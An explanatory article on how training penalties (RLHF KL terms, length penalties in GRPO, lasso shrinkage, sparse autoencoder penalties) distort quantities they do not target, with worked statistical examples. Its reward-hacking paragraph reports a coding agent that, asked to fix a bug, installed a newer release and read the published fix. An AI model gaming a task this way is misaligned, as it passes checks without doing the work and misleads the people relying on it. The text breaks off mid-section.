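# Training penalties that distort quantities they were never meant to constrain

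## What a training penalty is and how it can distort another quantity

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also stated higher confidence in them, even though the penalty depended only on length.

Side effects of this kind are common in machine learning and older than language models. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its parameters, so as to make one score as good as possible. That score is the objective. A penalty, or regularizer, is a term that the designer adds to the objective to make some property costly, for example the number of variables in a regression or the length of an answer. A coefficient sets the price. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes the general form roughly like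 this:

score to maximise = reward − λ × penalty

With λ at zero the penalty has no effect, and a larger λ gives it more weight relative to the reward. If the objective is an error to minimise, the penalty is added rather than subtracted. The targeted quantity is the property the designer wants to hold down. An untargeted quantity is any other property that the penalty changes. In the opening case, length was the targeted quantity and confidence was an untargeted one.

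### How a language model is trained after pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and learns to produce more of the kind that score well.

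Researchers call the model at this last stage a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability that it produces answer y given prompt x. The model generates one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of that product is a sum with one term per token, so longer answers have more terms.

The scores come from one of two places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model r(x, y) to their choices. The usual version assumes that

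probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 points means about 88 percent. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer instead, and typically gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. If training pushes hard enough against it, the policy can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, which Lambert treats as an unavoidable risk of RLHF. The standard guard is a penalty on distance from a reference policy, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

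KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference policy gives each 50 percent, and the trained policy gives them 90 and 10. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so the order matters. The version above, which averages over the trained policy's own answers, goes by the name of reverse KL. It grows large when the trained policy puts real weight on answers that were very unlikely under the reference. The full RLHF objective is then

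maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is the coefficient. This problem has a known exact solution:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The best policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by its reward. A large β keeps the reweighting mild.

Real training only approaches that solution, by many small updates. A widely used method for them is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with its neighbours. In its standard form the advantage of answer i is

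Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Some developers drop the division. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its models of that name, describes a large run that used 16 answers per prompt and took the plain difference from the group average as the advantage. If one answer in a group of four is right, this version gives it an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25.

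If all four answers in the group are correct, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. With a length penalty, the shorter correct answers score above the group average and the longer ones below it. The penalty alone then determines the update, and training makes some correct answers less likely only because they are long. The Xiaomi team applies its length penalty only to correct answers, and only in groups where enough answers are correct, so the penalty does not affect hard prompts.

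### What counts as distortion

Let φ be anything one can measure about the trained result, such as average stated confidence or the size of a regression coefficient. Train twice on the same data with the same settings, once with the penalty switched off and once with it on. The drift in φ is

Δφ = average of φ with the penalty − average of φ without it

A penalty distorts a quantity φ when the penalty does not target φ and φ drifts in the same direction over repeated runs. Lamparth and colleagues define drift similarly but more narrowly. They compare the exact optimum before and after someone edits a reward to remove a bias, and they count only features that the true reward does not depend on. They point out that comparing averages can miss changes that don't affect the mean. They also prove that scores computed on a fixed set of test answers are not enough, in general, to distinguish a bias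 that has gone from one that has moved elsewhere, so φ has to be measured on the trained policy's own output.

Several other things look like distortion, and the remedies differ.

Every penalty is meant to give up some of the main objective in exchange for the targeted property. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that a reverse KL penalty preserved a model's factuality and calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy), but that the model improved less at mathematics than one trained without the penalty. Staying close to the reference policy limits such gains, and a designer who sets β accepts some loss of this kind, so the main score does not count as an untargeted quantity.

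A penalty can also be too strong. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compared length coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2 in reasoning models and found that the larger ones reduced accuracy more for the same amount of shortening. A smaller coefficient is the obvious remedy for excess strength, but it doesn't solve distortion, because the other quantity still drifts at the coefficient that achieves the intended effect. In practice the two problems overlap, since lowering the coefficient usually reduces both. To distinguish them, one has to check whether any coefficient produces the targeted property without the drift.

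Statisticians often accept bias on purpose. An estimate can be wrong because it leans to one side (bias) or because it varies from sample to sample (variance), and pulling estimates towards zero increases bias but reduces variance. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) describes this trade for the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the regression coefficients, and finds it especially useful when the signal is weak compared with the noise. The same shrinkage that may improve forecasts will mislead anyone who reads the coefficients as effect sizes. A non-zero drift therefore does not settle whether the penalty was a mistake.

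Distortion by a penalty is hardest to distinguish from reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that maximises a stand-in reward while degrading or bypassing the real goal. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a coding agent that, when asked to repair a bug, installed a newer release of the same software and read the published fix. The reward there is fixed and the policy exploits a gap between it and the task, so the reward or the environment needs repair. Distortion comes from the added penalty and doesn't require a policy to find such a gap. The lasso, for example, shrinks coefficients with no agent involved. The two can still overlap. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish their work from analyses of a fixed reward, yet call the effect they found a new type of reward hacking. Both descriptions fit because the penalty sets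 off the drift and flaws in the reward model help determine its direction.

### Four routes to another quantity

A penalty can affect an untargeted quantity in at least four ways, and more than one may occur in the same training run.

The most general is correlation. Take the exact solution above and subtract λ × length from the reward. Differentiating shows that, as λ rises, the average of any other property φ changes at the rate

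− (covariance of φ with length) / β

where the covariance is over the policy's own answers to the prompt. Properties that tend to go with long answers decline, and those that go with short answers increase. Only a property with zero covariance stays put, and then only for a small change in λ. For instance, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that a length penalty moved models towards shorter grammatical constructions, including some that they had not met in training.

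A penalty can also distort another quantity when its strength depends on answer length or reward scale. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a KL penalty summed over tokens has an effective strength of β times the length of the answer, which can unintentionally favour short answers. Similarly, multiplying every reward by ten without changing β has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten.

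The penalty can also go wrong in the code, which has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. An estimate that is right on average can still have the wrong gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the parameters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that one common estimator, placed directly in the training loss, has a gradient that averages to zero, so it does not pull the policy towards the reference at any value of β.

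The remaining way a penalty can distort another quantity is through a single parameter that controls two things. In the lasso, λ determines which variables stay in the regression and how far their coefficients shrink. The 2008 review *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* describes the relaxed lasso, a variant that uses a separate parameter for each.

### Selection, magnitude and the refit test

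Selection is the choice of which variables, features or answers a method keeps or favours. Magnitude is how large a value, or how much probability, the method gives each one it keeps. Shrinkage occurs when a penalty makes magnitudes systematically too small.

There is a direct way to check for it, which can go by the name of the refit test:

1. Train with the penalty and record which items it kept.
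2. Freeze that selection and remove the penalty.
3. Estimate the magnitudes again, changing nothing else.
4. See whether they move mostly in one direction.

Econometricians have long used the first three steps as a separate method. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) presents it as Post-Lasso, which runs the lasso, keeps the variables with nonzero coefficients, and fits those again by ordinary least squares. Refitting undoes the shrinkage and, according to the textbook, sometimes improves predictions, though shrinkage can also be useful.

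The evidence of distortion is the direction in which refitting moves the magnitudes. A better fit proves little, because refitting cannot worsen the fit to the data it uses. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In one trained with a lasso-type penalty, refitting raised the magnitudes by nearly a quarter on average. In another, which has no such penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, refitting also improved the fit somewhat but left the average magnitude unchanged.

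A variable may survive selection partly because it looked strong by chance in that particular sample, and refitting on the same sample will then overestimate its magnitude. Refitting on fresh data avoids most of this problem.

The test is harder to apply to a language model. Selection here means which answers gain probability, which in GRPO depends on the sign of the advantage, and magnitude means how much probability they end up with. But no answer's probability ever falls to exactly zero, so there is no definite set of selected answers to hold fixed. One would have to fix something looser, such as the ranking of the answers, and then find an outside standard for how probable each should be. When a program can check the answers, one candidate is how often they are correct, but if the only standard is a reward model, it is much less clear what the undistorted magnitudes would be.

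## The lasso: why selecting variables shrinks them, and how to undo it

Ordinary least squares gives each predictor in a regression a coefficient and picks the coefficients that minimise the squared prediction errors. It almost never sets one to exactly zero, so with hundreds of predictors the result is hard to interpret, and it can change a lot from one sample to the next. Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed limiting the total size of the coefficients as well. As a penalty, the idea reads:

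minimise: ½ × (sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of absolute coefficients)

"Lasso" is short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Unlike least squares, it sets some coefficients to exactly zero.

### Soft-thresholding

Suppose that the predictors are uncorrelated and that each has length one. The problem then splits into a separate one for each coefficient. If z is the least-squares estimate and b the value to choose, the task is to minimise

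½(z − b)² + λ|b|

For positive b, the slope of this expression is b − z + λ, which is zero at b = z − λ. That answer is positive only if z is larger than λ. For negative b the same reasoning gives b = z + λ, which requires z to be below −λ. If z lies anywhere between −λ and λ, the expression rises in both directions away from zero, and the best choice is b = 0. The whole rule is

b = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0)

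and statisticians call it soft-thresholding. Take three least-squares estimates of 5, 1.5 and 0.4, and set λ = 1. The lasso returns 4, 0.5 and 0. It has dropped the weakest predictor, but it has also taken a fifth off the strongest and two thirds off the middle one.

Other penalties give different results on the same numbers. A fixed penalty of λ for each nonzero coefficient leads to hard thresholding, which keeps an estimate unchanged if it exceeds √(2λ) and otherwise sets it to zero. Here the cut-off is 1.41 and the estimates become 5, 1.5 and 0. Ridge regression uses a penalty of λb², which divides every estimate by 1 + 2λ. The estimates become 1.67, 0.5 and 0.13, so all of them shrink but none is removed. Ryan Tibshirani gives all three solutions in the lecture notes *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*.

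The lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps because of the shape of its penalty. To hold a coefficient at zero against a modest pull from the data, a penalty needs a positive slope at zero. The lasso's penalty is also convex, which means its slope never falls as the coefficient grows. A convex penalty with slope λ at zero therefore has a slope of at least λ for all larger coefficients, and it pushes large coefficients toward zero at least as hard as small ones.

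Giving up convexity increases computing time. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) timed the lasso and best-subset selection on problems with 500 observations and 100 predictors. The lasso took under a hundredth of a second for 100 values of λ. Best-subset selection, which searches for the best-fitting set of a given size and applies no shrinkage, typically took an hour or more for a single size, using a commercial solver.

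The 1996 paper applies the lasso and best-subset selection to data relating eight clinical measures to the level of prostate-specific antigen in men about to have surgery. Both methods kept the same three predictors: cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles. The lasso's coefficients were smaller than those from a least-squares fit to all eight predictors, while the best-subset coefficients tended to be larger. Robert Tibshirani notes that such increases are common when predictors are positively correlated, because a kept variable then takes over part of the effect of those left out.

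### One λ for two jobs

The lasso removes useless predictors only if λ exceeds the estimates they produce by chance. If every least-squares estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate among p useless predictors is typically a little below √(2 log p). *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (Zhang, 2010) sets λ to this level in much of its theory. With 1,000 useless predictors, this level is about 3.7. The lasso then removes nearly all of them, but it also shrinks the estimate of every real effect by 3.7, so a true coefficient of 5 comes out at about 1.3.

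Anyone who wants good predictions will choose a smaller λ. Suppose the true coefficients are 3 and 0, and the least-squares estimates are 3.2 and 0.5. Setting λ = 0.5 removes the useless variable and shrinks the real one's coefficient to 2.7, for a total squared error of 0.09. Setting λ = 0.35 gives 2.85 and 0.15, for a total of 0.045. Prediction is better with the useless variable left in, because a λ large enough to remove it shrinks the real coefficient too much.

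Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, calculated that with one real and one useless predictor, a lasso tuned for the smallest prediction error picks the right model with probability 1/4, regardless of the amount of data or the correlation between the predictors. It does so only when least squares overestimates the real predictor's coefficient by more than the size of the useless predictor's estimated coefficient, because shrinkage then corrects an error. With d uncorrelated predictors, of which one is real, the probability is 1/(2d), or 5 percent for ten predictors.

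Their simulations agree with the calculation. With samples of 40, 400 and 4,000, the tuned lasso found the right one of two predictors in 16 to 27 percent of runs, and the right two of four in 9 to 20 percent. Its average squared error, which it was tuned to minimize, was still only 46 to 67 percent of that of least squares.

Adding predictors makes the conflict worse. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) uses the lasso to work out which variables in a large network are neighbours, meaning that they depend directly on one another. In a case where only one pair of variables is related, the probability of selecting a wrong set of neighbours under the λ that predicts best tends to 1 as the number of observations and variables grows. A larger λ can find the right set if the correlations meet certain conditions.

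The larger λ makes the estimated magnitudes less accurate. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) describes this trade-off in terms of the sample size n. When the lasso uses the plain sum of squared errors, the coefficients approach their true values at the best possible rate only if λ grows no faster than √n. But if λ grows that slowly, the probability of selecting exactly the right variables stays below 1 however much data there is. If λ grows faster, selection can succeed, but the coefficients converge more slowly.

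In practice, this conflict mostly shows up as a model with too many variables. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, which chose λ by prediction error on separate data, the lasso consistently kept far more variables than best-subset selection. Sparser lasso models were available, but they shrank the coefficients of the relevant variables too much to predict well.

### Correlated predictors

When predictors are correlated, the penalty no longer takes λ off each coefficient. Let A be the set of predictors that the lasso keeps, X_A the table of their values, and s the list of their signs, +1 or −1. Then, as Ryan Tibshirani shows,

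lasso coefficients = least squares on A − λ (X_Aᵀ X_A)⁻¹ s

For two kept predictors with a correlation of 0.5 and λ = 1, the lasso shrinks each coefficient by 0.67 if the coefficients have the same sign and by 2 if they have opposite signs. With three predictors, a coefficient can grow. Suppose the first predictor has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the other two, the other two have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, and least squares gives all three a coefficient of 3. The lasso with λ = 1 then gives 3.91, 1.64 and 1.64. But the sum of the absolute coefficients always falls, so for correlated predictors the refit test is more reliable on that sum than on single coefficients.

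When predictors are correlated, the penalty can also change which variables are selected. Suppose two real predictors are uncorrelated with each other and each has a true coefficient of 3, while a useless third predictor has a correlation of 0.6 with both. Without noise, least squares recovers 3, 3 and 0 exactly, but the lasso with λ = 1 gives 1.57, 1.57 and 0.71. One unit of the useless predictor can stand in for 0.6 units of each real one, and it adds 1 to the penalty instead of 1.2.

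Changing λ doesn't solve this. After the lasso shrinks the real coefficients, part of their effect remains in the prediction errors, and the useless predictor is correlated with what remains. That correlation and the threshold for including a variable are both proportional to λ, so λ cancels. Zou derived the resulting condition, which uses the coefficients from regressing the useless predictor on the real ones. If these coefficients, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding real predictor's effect, add up to more than 1 or less than −1, the lasso can't reliably find the right set of predictors, even with unlimited data. Here the sum is 1.2. Meinshausen and Bühlmann needed a nearly identical condition, and Ryan Tibshirani describes the assumptions behind such results in his notes as hard to believe in practice.

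### Removing the shrinkage

The most direct remedy is to refit the kept variables without the penalty, as in the post-lasso of the previous section. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, proved that refitting converges to the truth at least as fast as the lasso, with less bias. This holds even when the lasso has missed some real variables, because the missed ones tend to have small coefficients. Refitting converges strictly faster if the lasso has kept every real variable and not too many others. In their simulations, with 100 observations, 500 predictors and five real effects, the two methods performed about equally when the effects were very weak, and refitting was clearly better when they were of intermediate strength. When the effects were strong, it helped to drop the smallest lasso coefficients before refitting.

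The relaxed lasso, which Meinshausen (2007) proposed, has a second parameter for the amount of shrinkage. Hastie and colleagues use a simple version of it:

relaxed coefficients = g × (lasso) + (1 − g) × (least squares on the kept variables)

With g = 1 the relaxed lasso is the ordinary lasso, and with g = 0 it is a full refit. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) objects that the relaxed lasso keeps any mistakes the lasso made in choosing variables, which the second parameter cannot correct.

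Zou's adaptive lasso changes the prices instead. It starts from a preliminary estimate of each coefficient and charges λ divided by the size of that estimate, raised to some power q. Large coefficients then cost little, and those near zero cost a lot. For uncorrelated predictors the rule is

b = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ/|z|^q, 0)

The problem remains convex, so the usual lasso software can solve it. Zou proved that, as the sample grows, the method finds the right variables and estimates their coefficients as precisely as if those variables were known in advance. Statisticians call this the oracle property. With q = 1, it requires sound preliminary estimates and a λ that grows without limit but more slowly than √n. Least squares can supply the preliminary estimates when there are fewer predictors than observations. Otherwise they must come from another method, whose errors then affect the penalty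 weights.

Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, gave up convexity. They asked for a penalty that sets small estimates to zero, leaves large ones nearly unbiased, and never makes the answer jump when the data change slightly. The lasso fails on bias, and hard thresholding fails on jumps. Their own penalty, the smoothly clipped absolute deviation or SCAD, has the lasso's slope λ for coefficients up to λ. The slope then falls in a straight line and reaches zero at aλ, with a = 3.7 as the suggested value. For a positive z above λ and uncorrelated predictors, the solution is

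- z − λ, if z is at most 2λ
- ((a − 1)z − aλ) / (a − 2), if z is between 2λ and aλ
- z, if z is larger than aλ

The slope of Zhang's minimax concave penalty (MCP) also starts at λ, but it begins to fall immediately, as λ − b/c, and reaches zero at b = cλ. The solution is (z − λ)/(1 − 1/c) for z between λ and cλ, and z for larger values. As c grows, MCP approaches the lasso.

The table applies each rule to the earlier example with λ = 1.

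| Method | Estimate for z = 5 | z = 1.5 | z = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Relaxed lasso, g = 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Adaptive lasso, q = 1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0 |
| SCAD, a = 3.7 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MCP, c = 3 | 5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Hard thresholding | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |

All of them select the same two predictors, but they differ in how they treat the middle one, for which a real effect is hardest to distinguish from chance.

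Less shrinkage can also improve selection. Zhang compared the methods on 300 observations and 200 predictors, with nonzero coefficients half as large as the standard deviation of the noise. When 10 predictors had nonzero coefficients, the lasso at the √(2 log p) level selected exactly the right set in 45 percent of runs, and MCP did so in 77 percent. With 40, the figures were 0 and 81 percent. Even at its best fixed λ, the lasso selected the right set of 40 in only 1 percent of runs, compared with 83 percent for MCP and 45 percent for SCAD. The more nonzero coefficients the lasso shrinks, the more of their effect it leaves unexplained, which leads it to select irrelevant variables.

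Zhang's guarantees require every real coefficient to be larger than cλ. A nonconvex problem can also have several local solutions, and the theory covers the one that Zhang's algorithm computes. MCP's advantage in the simulations may not carry over to prediction on other data. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) reports that the relaxed lasso has been comparable or superior to MCP in extensive benchmarks across various settings, so it uses the relaxed lasso as its main bias-corrected benchmark.

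### Confidence intervals from the debiased lasso

None of these methods directly provides a trustworthy margin of error for one particular coefficient. In 2014 three groups published closely related solutions. Zhang and Zhang did so in *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2011), which had first circulated three years earlier. Van de Geer and colleagues wrote another. The third came from Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*. They take the lasso's answer and correct it once:

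debiased = lasso + (1/n) × M Xᵀ (y − X × lasso)

The bracket holds the lasso's prediction errors, and multiplying by Xᵀ measures how strongly each predictor is still associated with them. For a kept predictor, that association is due entirely to the penalty. The matrix M corrects for correlations among the predictors. When there are none, the step adds back what the lasso removed: 4 becomes 5, 0.5 becomes 1.5, and the zero becomes 0.4. The method therefore loses the selection, because it returns an estimate for every predictor, including those the lasso dropped.

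For uncorrelated predictors this is only a long way round to least squares. Its use is in problems with more predictors than observations, where least squares has no unique answer. M would ideally be the inverse of the predictors' covariance matrix, but that inverse doesn't exist in such problems. Van de Geer and colleagues estimate a substitute, on the assumption that most entries of the true inverse are zero. Javanmard and Montanari dropped that assumption. They choose each row of M to make the variance as small as possible while keeping the remaining bias under a set limit. A 95 percent interval for coefficient i is then

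debiased estimate ± 1.96 × σ × √(Qᵢᵢ / n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Q is M times the sample covariance matrix times the transpose of M.

The interval is valid only if very few predictors have real effects. Let s₀ be the number that do. The bias that remains after the correction is of order s₀ log p / n, while the standard error is of order 1/√n. For the bias to be negligible, s₀ must be small compared with √n / log p, which is about 10 with 10,000 observations and 20,000 predictors. Estimating the coefficients well only requires s₀ to be small compared with n / log p, which is about 1,000. The theory leaves the constants open, so these numbers only indicate scale.

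Javanmard and Montanari left open whether tests could work under the milder requirement, and *De-biasing the Lasso* (2015) took up that question for normally distributed predictors. A review and replication of their method, *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026), still states the strict condition for its intervals. It also assumes that no combination of predictors is close to redundant, because no method can divide an effect between two identical predictors.

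### Bias in a coefficient that carries no penalty

Many regressions estimate one effect, such as that of a treatment, and include other variables only as controls. Penalising the controls can make the treatment estimate wrong, even when the treatment's own coefficient is not penalised.

Suppose that sicker patients receive higher doses of a drug, with a correlation of 0.8 between severity and dose. Severity lengthens the hospital stay with a coefficient of 1, and the drug has no effect. Severity and dose each have a variance of 1. If the squared error is averaged over patients and a penalty of λ = 0.18 applies to severity alone, the severity coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5 and the dose coefficient rises from 0 to 0.4. This happens because the dose coefficient isn't penalized and dose is correlated with severity, so it picks up part of severity's effect. Each unit taken off the severity coefficient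 adds 0.8 units to the dose coefficient, and once λ reaches 0.36, the drug appears to have an effect of 0.8.

Hahn and colleagues named this regularization-induced confounding in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016). A confounder is a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. When the analyst includes one in the model, the penalty shrinks its coefficient, so the model only partly adjusts for it.

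Shrinking the control's coefficient all the way to zero does the same damage, even when that coefficient is very small. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the severity coefficient is only 0.02. A lasso with a cut-off near √(log n / n), about 0.03, will usually drop severity. The dose coefficient then absorbs 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. Because the standard error is only about 0.01, this bias makes a nominal 95 percent interval miss the true value more than a third of the time. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2013), in *Supplementary Appendix for "Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls"*, show that with a single control, the usual estimate after selection does not approach a normal distribution as the sample grows.

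Their remedy, double selection, appears in the main paper, *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (2012):

1. Use the lasso to find controls that predict the outcome.
2. Use the lasso again to find controls that predict the treatment.
3. Regress the outcome on the treatment and every control found in either step, by ordinary least squares.

Double selection keeps severity because it predicts the dose so well. A control can be lost only if it is weakly related to both dose and outcome, and the resulting bias is then small because it is roughly the product of those two weak relationships. In the paper's experiments, methods that selected from one equation alone essentially failed, while double selection gave much better inference. However, double selection needs both equations to involve few controls. Javanmard and Montanari summarise the requirement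 this way: the square of the number involved, times log p, must be small compared with n. *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods* (2019) examines samples of realistic size, where missing controls can still bias both double selection and the debiased lasso.

*Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) shows that the problem also affects flexible models built from decision trees. Its remedy, similar in spirit to double selection, is to estimate each person's probability of receiving the treatment and then include that estimate among the predictors. The paper notes that some bias can be worth accepting because it may reduce the average error. But in the hospital example, the size of the bias depends on the correlation between dose and severity and on how much the penalty shrinks severity's coefficient, not on how uncertain anyone is about the drug. *Horseshoe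 Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) includes a simulation of variables that strongly predict treatment but only weakly predict survival, since aggressive shrinkage can bias the estimated effect there even if the model is otherwise correct.

### The case for shrinkage

The lasso's shrinkage is often useful for prediction. In the earlier example of uncorrelated predictors, where the least-squares estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, least squares has a mean squared error of 1 per coefficient. Soft-thresholding with λ = 1 has a mean squared error of about 0.15 when the true coefficient is zero and about 2 when it is large. Hard thresholding with the same cut-off has errors of about 0.80 and 1. Both rules keep the same useless predictors, but soft-thresholding gives them smaller coefficients, so they add less error. At this cut-off, the lasso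 has a lower average error than hard thresholding if fewer than about two fifths of the coefficients are large and the rest are zero.

Hastie and colleagues tested the trade-off by simulation, tuning each method on separate validation data. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance the predictors explain divided by the variance of the noise) from 0.05 to 6. With 100 observations and 10 predictors, the lasso predicted better than best-subset selection up to a ratio of about 1.2. With 500 observations and 100 predictors, it did so up to about 0.4. With 1,000 predictors and at most 100 observations, best-subset selection often failed to overtake the lasso at any ratio they tested.

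Which side of the crossing matters in practice depends on the data. At a ratio of 1, a perfect model would explain half of the variance, which Hastie and colleagues consider rare in noisy observational data. They consider a fifth, or a ratio of 0.25, more typical. An earlier study by Bertsimas, King and Mazumder found best-subset selection consistently better, but it used ratios from about 2 to 10. The newer comparison may be somewhat unfair to best-subset selection, because its solver had only three minutes per problem. The comparison also measured prediction, not whether the methods found the right variables.

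The relaxed lasso matched or beat every other method in nearly all of these simulations. It kept the shrinkage when the signal was weak and removed it when the signal was strong. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* reaches a similar design by adding shrinkage instead of removing it. It selects by counting variables, then applies a separate shrinkage penalty because selection alone predicts poorly when the signal is weak. The results therefore favour setting shrinkage separately from selection rather than always removing it.

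Shrinkage also offsets the extra flexibility that comes from searching for variables. A method's effective degrees of freedom measure how closely it adapts to its data. Least squares on five variables fixed in advance has five. If the method first searches through many candidates for the best five, the number can be much higher, because the search itself fits some of the noise. For the lasso, the number equals the average number of variables kept, so the shrinkage removes just as much flexibility as the search adds.

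### Refitting on the data that made the selection

As the previous section noted, refitting on the same sample overestimates variables that survived partly by chance. That error can exceed the lasso's own.

Suppose a true coefficient is 1, its estimate has a standard error of 1, and the lasso uses λ = 2. The lasso keeps the variable in about 16 percent of samples. In those samples, the lasso's estimate averages about 0.5 and the refitted estimate averages about 2.5, so refitting triples the average error. If the true coefficient is 5, the lasso nearly always keeps the variable. The refitted estimate is then right on average, while the lasso's averages about 3. Whether refitting brings the estimate closer to the truth therefore depends on how large the true coefficient is relative to the cut-off, which an analyst usually doesn't know.

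The confidence intervals are also wrong. The standard formula, the refitted estimate plus or minus 1.96, assumes that the variable was chosen before anyone saw the data. When the true coefficient is 1, this interval contains it in only about 84 percent of the samples in which the lasso keeps the variable. When the true coefficient is 0, the interval never contains it, because the lasso keeps the variable only if its estimate is above 2 or below −2. Every useless variable that the lasso keeps will therefore look statistically significant.

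An analyst can get fresh data for the refit by selecting variables on one half of the sample and refitting on the other. The standard error is then about 1.4 times as large as with all the data, and the selection is less reliable. Double selection and the debiased lasso can use the whole sample because they estimate coefficients the analyst named beforehand, or all of them, rather than only those that happened to look strong.

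## Sparse autoencoders: penalising which features fire without shrinking them

For every token a language model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to use this list to identify the concepts the model is representing, but a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents far more concepts than the list has entries. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and only a few concepts are present at any one token.

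A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder then adds up the matching directions:

reconstruction x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on make up the dictionary, and b is a constant offset. A feature fires when its strength is above zero. The standard encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias for each feature and replaces negative results with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Training minimises

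‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Since no strength is negative, the second term is the lasso's penalty. Unlike the lasso, an SAE learns the predictors (the directions) as well as the strengths, and its encoder estimates the strengths in a single pass instead of solving a new regression for every input. Every direction must have length one. Otherwise training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

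### Shrinkage in a single feature

The smallest example comes from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose there is only one feature, and the value to reconstruct is 1. The loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

The loss (1 − f)² + λf has slope −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the loss is therefore lowest when the input 1 is reconstructed as 1/2. The loss is 0.75 there, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The lower activation does not make the result sparser, since one feature fires either way.

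The lasso formula in the previous section has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so soft-thresholding shrinks coefficients by the full λ. The SAE loss has no such factor, so the shrinkage is λ/2.

To measure shrinkage in a trained SAE, Rajamanoharan and colleagues look for the number γ by which one should divide all the reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the inputs. The solution is

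γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of (x̂ · x)

An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and shrinkage lowers γ. In the example, γ = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x would be misleading, because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input on average even without shrinkage. In standard SAEs, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose.

### The Gated SAE

A standard encoder both detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are. Detection needs a penalty, or too many features would fire, but the same penalty biases the estimates. The Gated SAE gives each job its own path:

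1. The gate path computes a score for each feature, πᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b) + gᵢ, where wᵢ is a learned direction and gᵢ a bias. The feature fires if its score is above zero.
2. The magnitude path computes ReLU(sᵢ × wᵢ · (x − b) + mᵢ). It uses the same direction wᵢ but has its own positive scale sᵢ and bias mᵢ.
3. The output is the magnitude if the gate is open and zero if it is shut.

Sharing wᵢ means that the design adds only two numbers per feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried fully separate paths, which did slightly worse.

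The loss has three terms:

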